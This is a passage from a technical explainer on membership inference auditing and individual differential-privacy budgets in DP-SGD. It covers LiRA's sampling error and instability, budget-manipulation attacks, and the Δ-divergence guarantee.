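Suppose the models without a mislabelled photograph have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the models with it have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then s is 2.2/2.2 = 1. A threshold at 1.0 lies exactly one standard deviation from each mean, so both error rates are 15.9% and TPR − FPR is 0.683. In general, the threshold that lies s standard deviations from both means gives

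TPR − FPR = 2Φ(s) − 1

The best possible test on these two curves reaches an advantage of 0.685, so the simpler formula is a close approximation. When the two standard deviations are equal, s is half the separation μ in the Gaussian formula.

For an ordinary photograph, the means might be 2.2 and 2.4 with standard deviations of 1. The model gives the label a probability of about 90% whether or not it trained on the photograph. Here s is 0.1 and the gap is 0.08.

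LiRA doesn't measure the strict per-record advantage, because the other records change from one shadow model to the next. It corresponds to the "other stays unknown" columns in the clinic's table. If the other records are independent of the target's record, even the best attack of this kind can't have a higher advantage than the average per-record advantage over the possible sets of other records. LiRA's result also depends on how well the bell curves fit, especially in the tails, which determine the error rates at very low false-positive rates.

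### Sampling error

Suppose an auditor trains 256 models with a record and 256 without it, and counts how many of each the attack labels "member". With N models on each side, the standard error of TPR − FPR is

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/N + FPR(1 − FPR)/N)

The standard error of the estimated advantage is largest when the true and false positive rates are both one half. With 256 models trained on the record and 256 trained without it, the standard error is then 0.044, so the 95% margin of error can be up to ±0.087. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 can take 5,000 models in each group.

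Measuring low false-positive rates takes even more models. If none of the 256 models without the record produces a false positive, the actual rate could still be as high as 1.4%, according to the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions that Tobaben and colleagues use for true-positive rates. Aerni and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling 500 canaries, records that are all meant to be highly exposed. Their 64 models give 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

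Choosing the threshold after seeing the results biases the estimated advantage upward. Suppose a record has no effect on the model, so its true advantage is 0. If the auditor tries every threshold on 256 models trained with the record and 256 trained without it, the largest TPR − FPR will be 0.053 on average. If the auditor repeats this for 1,000 such records, the largest estimate is expected to be about 0.17, so a search for the most exposed record can identify someone as vulnerable when nobody is. The auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold and the record with one set of models and measuring the error rates on another.

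The separation score has a smaller bias of the same kind. Its numerator is an absolute value, so chance differences between the two means never cancel out. For a record with no effect and 256 models on each side, it gives an estimated advantage of about 0.03.

### Do the results repeat?

An auditor may want a list of the most exposed records, for instance to give them extra protection. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested whether repeating the whole procedure produces the same list. For each setting, they trained 256 shadow models, with any given record in the training data of 128 of them, and repeated this with fresh randomness.

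At extremely low false-positive rates, LiRA flagged very different records from run to run. Earlier research had found the same for six leading attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of records on both lists divided by the number on either was below 0.4, so two lists of 100 records would share at most 57. Rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier, but the very top of the ranking still changed between runs.

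Some of this instability can arise even when every record has the same risk. Suppose the attack has a 50% chance of flagging each of 100 photographs in any run. Each run flags about 50 of them, and two runs have about 25 in common out of the 75 that either run flags, an overlap of only 0.33. A short list from one run is therefore a poor guide to whom to protect, and people missing from it may still be at risk.

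Jebreel and colleagues also found that researchers often overstate the attack's accuracy by choosing its threshold using the target model's true membership labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. With such thresholds, every "member" verdict at the strictest setting was correct. They then set thresholds from the shadow models alone, for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting. On average, 91% of "member" verdicts were correct if 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% were correct if 1% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the thresholds from different shadow models typically differed from their median by 27%, compared with 7.5% at a rate of 0.1%.

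They conclude that LiRA is less effective and less reliable than earlier work suggested. The precautions cut its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%, and starting from a pre-trained model cut it to 0.5%. But these rates are calculated over all the photographs together, so they don't measure the risk to the most exposed one.

### What a low measured value means

Suppose an auditor fixes the threshold in advance, trains 256 models with Maria's record and 256 without it, and measures an advantage of 0.02. Allowing for sampling error, this attack's true advantage against her record is probably below 0.11. For a model trained without differential privacy, this is useful evidence because it rules out the near-certain exposure that Aerni and colleagues found for some photographs.

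A measured advantage is evidence about only one attack on one record. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on the true advantage. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) showed how misleading a weak attack can be. MemGuard is a defence that adds noise to a model's predictions, and its designers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3% on one dataset, an advantage of 0.006. Song and Mittal attacked the same defence with simple thresholds that took the defence into account and reached 74.2%, an advantage of 0.484. They were also early to score each record's own probability of membership, and they found that it varied widely within one dataset.

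Even LiRA may be a weak attack in some settings. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) study how many records from the population an attacker needs for comparison. In their setting, the mechanism publishes the average of n records plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is ρ times the population's. The attacker knows neither the population's mean nor its covariance, which describes how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. Their threshold for a successful attack is low, a TPR of at least 51% and an FPR of at most 49%, which gives an advantage of at least 0.02.

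They prove that, up to a constant factor, the attacker can need

n + n²ρ²

comparison records. For 1,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, this is about 11,000, or eleven times as many records as the mechanism used. An attacker who knows the covariance in advance needs only about 100. The best test has to give each attribute the right weight, as in Azize and Basu's score, and the weights depend on the covariance.

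Existing attacks calculate a fixed quantity, such as the model's loss on the record, and use comparison data only to decide how low a loss is suspicious. LiRA's shadow models typically draw on about 2n records in total, and collecting more would hardly help. Haghifam and colleagues therefore warn that audits with such attacks may understate the risk from someone with a large public dataset and a better test. By the same theorem, attackers with little data can't reach an advantage of even 0.02 in this setting. The theorem concerns noisy averages, and it shows that no single attack with so little data works across a whole family of populations and mechanisms, which doesn't prove that any particular mechanism is hard to attack. It is still unknown how much a better-informed attack would gain against a neural network.

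## Individual privacy budgets: equal epsilon and delta, unequal advantage

Some records are more exposed than others because of what they contain, but a person's exposure can also depend on other people's choices. Some systems let each contributor choose their own ε, since people differ in how much they mind others learning that they contributed. An attacker can then have very different membership inference advantages against two people with the same ε and δ.

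Under *individual differential privacy*, person i has a budget ε_i. Adding, removing or replacing that person's record changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε_i, plus δ. The guarantee protects the record but not the choice of budget. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) explains why protecting both is difficult. If the budget were secret too, neighbouring datasets could differ in a person's record and budget together, and the stricter of the two budgets would apply. Any record could then be changed to any other in two steps, by way of a record with the strictest budget, ε\*. Each step changes a probability by at most a factor of e^ε\*, so the mechanism satisfies 2ε\* for everybody. If the strictest choice is 0.01, nobody's ε can be above 0.02, and larger budgets are of no use. Systems with individual budgets therefore treat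 the choices as fixed, and the organisation that trains the model knows them.

### Meeting a budget by sampling

Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, brought individual budgets to DP-SGD. Ordinary DP-SGD has to give everyone the smallest ε anyone asked for. In their *Sample* method, people who accept a larger ε appear in more batches, and the noise is the same for all.

The developer fixes the number of training steps and the average batch size. The program starts with the noise that the strictest group would need at the average sampling rate. For each group, it then finds the sampling rate that uses up the group's ε in the planned number of steps. Groups with larger budgets get higher rates, so the average batch is too big. The program lowers the noise a little, which lowers every group's rate, and repeats this until the average batch has the planned size.

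This improves accuracy considerably. In one test on CIFAR-10, 34% of the records had ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. The model classified 57.9% of new images correctly, compared with 52.8% when every record had ε = 1. (Budgets were random in this test. In practice people with similar data may make similar choices, and Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, show that the model can then work worse for people who resemble the stricter contributors.)

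Because the batch size is fixed, each person's sampling rate depends on everyone else's. If many people choose a small ε, they rarely appear in a batch, and the others must appear more often to fill it. The noise also increases, so everyone's ε and δ still hold.

### What the pair leaves free

For a single noisy release, the effect of sampling has a simple formula. If a release would satisfy (ε, δ) with Maria's record always included, then including it with probability q gives

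(ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)

and multiplies the advantage by q.

A Gaussian release with μ = 1.295 that always includes Maria satisfies (2, 0.08) and has an advantage of 0.48. Suppose the clinic instead includes her with probability 0.5 and uses less noise, with μ = 1.795. Without sampling, this release would satisfy (2.62, 0.16) and have an advantage of 0.63. The subsampling formula reduces the guarantee to (2, 0.08), and sampling halves the advantage to 0.32. Both releases therefore have the same ε and δ, but the attacker's advantage is about 50% higher in the first.

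Other people can move Maria from one kind of release towards the other. For example, the clinic runs one step of DP-SGD with an average sampling rate of 10% and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Maria chooses ε = 1.

| | Everyone chooses ε = 1 | Maria and 10% of patients choose ε = 1, the other 90% choose ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 1.26 | 2.66 |
| Maria's chance of being in the batch | 10% | 56% |
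| Chance for a patient with ε = 0.1 | – | 4.9% |
| Advantage against Maria | 0.031 | 0.084 |

Maria's guarantee is (1, 10⁻⁵) in both columns, but the advantage against her is 2.7 times as large in the right-hand one. Rare sampling with little noise, as in the left-hand column, means that a few releases reveal a lot about her and most reveal nothing, while frequent sampling with heavy noise means that most releases reveal a little. The right-hand column leaks more on average, which the advantage measures. She is slightly better off there only against an attacker who tolerates a false positive rate below about 1 in 30,000.

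Maria's group lowers the risk to the patients with stricter budgets. The advantage against each of them is 0.007, but it would be 0.009 if everyone had chosen 0.1. Boenisch and colleagues observed the same benefit when they ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers in which half of the records had ε = 10 and half had ε = 20. The records with ε = 10 were less exposed than in a model trained only on such records, and the risk to the others stayed about the same.

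### How large the effect can be

In 2026 a team of researchers calculated how much the size and ε of one group can increase the risk to people in another group whose own ε and δ are fixed. They considered a typical small training run, with 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. The first group had ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹², and the team varied the size and ε of the second. The advantage against a person in the first group ranged from 0.15 to 0.4. If a coin toss decides membership, the best attacker is therefore right between 57.5% and 70% of the time.

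Nobody can tell this from the pair (8, 10⁻¹²), since it allows almost any advantage. The upper end is close to 0.42, the advantage under plain Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ. A person would face that advantage if every batch contained her record.

Part of the spread comes from the very small δ. The advantage is the value of the privacy profile at ε = 0, and the profiles of all these mechanisms meet only at the agreed (ε, δ) pair. A smaller δ puts this meeting point further from ε = 0, which lets the advantages differ more. With ε = 8 and 32 for the two groups and δ = 10⁻¹², the team found advantages from 0.165 to 0.325 against the stricter group. With ε = 3 and 15 and δ = 10⁻³, which they chose to give roughly equal protection, the range was 0.245 to 0.315. The team says it set δ so low partly to make the effect easier to measure. It also notes that such small values do occur, since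 VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, used a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

Giving up the fixed batch size would not solve the problem, because any rule that derives a shared noise level from people's choices makes each person's profile depend on what the others choose. If the strictest or the most generous budget determines the noise, one person can change everyone's exposure.

### Experiments

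The team then looked for the effect in trained models. In ten settings using credit records, spoken letters, medical images and standard image sets, they randomly gave each record one of two budgets. They varied the share of records with the smaller budget from 20% to 80% and trained 512 shadow models to run LiRA.

The single-record measurements use the separation score instead of the advantage. The advantage can be calculated from the trade-off function, but when it is measured on a single record, the sampling error would be larger than most of the differences. The separation score is a reasonable substitute if the distribution of scores is roughly bell-shaped.

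The team contradicts itself when describing the result. In one sentence, the score rises with the share of people who have the larger budget, but according to the results table's caption, it rises with the share who have the smaller one. The caption must be right, because it agrees with the team's calculation of the advantage, the clinic example, and the attacks they later build. Both groups become more exposed as more people choose the smaller budget.

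This trend was statistically significant in nine of the ten settings. The exception was the full MNIST set with budgets of 4 and 16, where the scores didn't change measurably. A cut-down MNIST, with 1,000 images of each of four digits and budgets of 16 and 50, showed the trend. One plausible reason for the exception is that any one image hardly affects a model trained on so many similar images, so this attack does no better when the theoretical advantage is larger.

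Changing the mix of budgets also changes the model, which could by itself affect how exposed records are. As a control, the team repeated the experiments with *Scale*, Boenisch and colleagues' other method, which samples everyone at the same rate and gives people with larger budgets a higher clipping limit. Suppose half of the people need a noise multiplier of 2 and half need 1, and the usual clipping limit is C. Scale adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.33C and sets the two clipping limits at 0.67C and 1.33C. Dividing the noise by each limit gives the 2 and 1 that the groups need. Other people's choices change the noise and the clipping limits together, so the ratio of the noise to a person's own limit stays the same, and so does that person's trade-off function.

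Under Scale, the scores still rose with the share of strict budgets, but the effect was about ten times smaller. The team attributes this smaller rise to changes in the model's behaviour and concludes that sampling causes most of the effect they observed. This is a convincing control because theory predicts no change in the advantage under Scale.

The experiments show the existence and direction of the effect, but they are less informative about the size of the risk in practice. The networks were small, several datasets had been cut down to save computing time, and LiRA is too noisy to measure one record's risk precisely.

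### Using other people's budgets against someone

If other people's strict privacy budgets expose Maria, a malicious developer could impose such budgets on them deliberately. Contributors usually agree to an upper limit on ε, and the developer may stay below it. The developer could therefore give Maria her full budget and everyone else a tiny one. This would stay within everyone's agreed limit, and checking each person's ε and δ would not reveal the attack.

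Contributors could do the same without the developer. In the team's example, five institutions train a model together on equal amounts of data. Four of them choose the budgets for 80% of the records, and by asking for very strict budgets they can raise the exposure of the fifth institution's records.

The team tested the developer's version on a dataset of credit card customers. They targeted 1,000 records one at a time, giving the target ε = 32 and all other records ε = 32, 16, 8 or 4. For each target and setting they trained 64 models, 256,000 in total. The 64 models differed only in whether their training data included the target, so this experiment, unlike the usual LiRA, concerns the per-record advantage in the strict sense. The attack made 62% of the targets more exposed, and the largest increase in the separation score was about 0.5. An increase from 0 to 0.5 would correspond to an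 advantage of 0.38.

Chance may explain part of these two figures. If 32 of the 64 models include the record, a record with no effect on the model gets an average score of about 0.1 by chance. Its score would rise between two settings about half of the time, so 62% is impressive only if the team ignored small rises. Among 1,000 such records, the largest rise would be about 0.35. The calculated advantages and the trend across nine settings are better evidence that the attack works than the results for single records.

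The attack also lowers the model's accuracy, since a model learns less from people with strict budgets. On the spoken letters, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.2% as the share of strict budgets rose from 20% to 80%. A sudden drop that large might make an honest developer suspicious of the contributors' choices. The team didn't test the version with colluding contributors because of the computing cost, but expects the effect of collusion to grow with the colluders' share of the data.

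### The Δ-divergence

*Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy that relies on comparing the trade-off curves of two mechanisms. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, its mechanism is safer against every attacker. The curves of mechanisms with the same ε and δ usually cross, so each mechanism is safer against some attackers. The paper measures how much protection someone could lose by choosing one such mechanism over the other.

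Take two mechanisms with trade-off functions f and g. The *Δ-divergence* from f to g is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) at every α

This quantity is how far the curve f must move left and down until no part of f is above g. Gomez and colleagues call it regret when they compare a reported curve with an exact one.

Suppose an attacker starts with some probability that Maria is a patient and chooses the test with the lowest error rate. Kaissis and colleagues also prove that the Δ-divergence is the largest amount, over all starting probabilities, by which his error rate falls when the clinic uses the mechanism with curve g instead of the one with curve f.

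Their example compares Laplace noise at ε = 1 with Gaussian noise at μ = 1:

| Attacker's starting probability that Maria is a patient | Error rate, Laplace noise | Error rate, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| 27% | 26.9% | 23.5% |

At even odds, Gaussian noise is safer by about half a percentage point, the most anyone can lose by choosing Laplace noise. At 27%, Laplace noise is safer by 3.4 points, the most anyone can lose by choosing Gaussian noise. The two divergences are therefore 0.005 and 0.034. The advantages, 0.393 for Laplace and 0.383 for Gaussian, reflect only the even-odds case, so someone who compared them would choose Gaussian noise.

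The advantage is a special case of this measure. The Δ-divergence from perfect privacy to any mechanism is half of that mechanism's advantage.

Kaissis and colleagues found large divergences even in ordinary training, where everyone has the same budget. Their starting run had a sampling rate of 1%, 500 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.54, which satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵). They then raised the sampling rate to up to 90% and the number of steps to up to 1,500, adding noise to keep the same pair. The divergence from the starting run grew to about 0.12. In a similar series at (4, 10⁻⁵), a divergence of 0.12 came with a 15% rise in the theoretical limit on reconstructing a training record. Larger batches and more steps are also the usual advice for training accurate private models.

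### A third number in the guarantee

The team proposes giving each person a limit on Δ-divergence, written Δ̄, in addition to ε and δ. The divergence is measured against ordinary training in which everyone has that person's budget. A mechanism satisfies the guarantee for a person if the divergence between their trade-off function and the ordinary one is at most Δ̄ in both directions. If a planned run doesn't meet the guarantee, the developer can use Scale, or add public data with a chosen budget to steady the sampling rates.

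The team considers a simpler remedy, a limit on the advantage, but rejects it because the advantage assumes that the target is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. This objection is only partly right. The attacker's accuracy depends on the prior, but the advantage limits the attacker's gain for every prior, as it did with the census. The Δ-divergence also compares mechanisms at each prior separately, so it detects differences that a limit on the advantage would miss, such as the 3.4 points between Laplace and Gaussian noise.

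The guarantee's weakness is that it limits only the absolute change in advantage. The team illustrates it with Δ̄ = 0.05, which allows the advantage to differ from the ordinary value by up to twice that, or 0.10. In the clinic's single training step, the advantage against Maria nearly tripled, from 0.031 to 0.084, but the divergence was at most 0.042, so the guarantee would have allowed the change.

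A Δ̄ limit of 0.05 is also very loose at low false-positive rates. Suppose ordinary training has the trade-off function of Gaussian noise with μ = 1, so an attacker can catch 1.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The Δ̄ limit alone would allow an attacker to catch 31%. Maria's ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵ lowers this maximum to 8%. Her ε and δ protect her against attackers who want very few false positives, and the Δ̄ limit protects her in the middle of the trade-off curve.

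The guarantee also depends on what counts as ordinary training. The team's example uses ten steps with a sampling rate of 10%. A developer who chose a larger batch for the comparison would get a different curve with the same ε and δ, and Kaissis and colleagues' results show that the two curves could be 0.12 apart. Contributors would learn little from Δ̄ without knowing the sampling rate and number of steps behind the comparison.

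### Promising a whole curve

The developer could instead promise Maria a trade-off function, and choose the sampling rates and noise so that her actual trade-off curve never falls below it. This requires no comparison with ordinary training, because the promised function is itself the guarantee. It also allows Maria to be protected better than promised, whereas the Δ̄ guarantee unnecessarily rejects a mechanism that protects someone much better than ordinary training would.

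The team mentions the option of promising a curve and sees two drawbacks. The curve would have to leave room for changes in the sampling rates, so it would allow a fairly large advantage. It would also be harder for contributors to understand than ε and δ, which few of them understand already.

Defining each person's budget by a Gaussian curve could reduce both problems. Gomez and colleagues found that such a curve describes DP-SGD almost exactly for runs with many steps and a fair amount of noise. Each person could choose a μ instead of an ε, and the program would look for sampling rates that meet each μ. Other people's choices would then have very little effect on that person's protection. Nobody appears to have tested this for individual budgets, and it would not work where the Gaussian curve fits badly.

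Scale already removes the dependence, and it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the three budgets, Scale reached 58.0% accuracy and Sample reached 57.9%. Scale was also ahead by less than half a percentage point on each of four other tasks, including text classification and fine-tuning a language model. The team suggests using sampling where Δ̄ permits, on the grounds that it gives better models, but these results offer little reason to accept the risk.

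Cyffers and Ziani question whether individual budgets are worth having. For the simple task of estimating an average, they compare the best weighted average with a cruder method that discards everyone whose ε is below a threshold and uses the threshold as everyone else's ε. Suppose 999 people choose ε = 1, one person chooses 0.01, and each holds a value between −½ and ½. Giving everyone ε = 0.01 produces a typical error of 0.14. Leaving out the person who chose 0.01 and giving everyone else ε = 1 reduces it to 0.016.

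With two budget levels, the mean squared error of the threshold method is at most four times that of the best weighted average, and at most twice if one group's data are public. With many levels the gap can grow without limit, but Cyffers and Ziani found it modest in most practical cases. Everyone whose data the method uses gets Laplace noise at an ε no larger than the one they chose, so other people's choices can strengthen their protection but not weaken it. With DP-SGD, the developer would also have to avoid discarding the strict records while keeping the batch size fixed, because the remaining people would then appear in batches more often, and the same ε and δ would again correspond to a different advantage.
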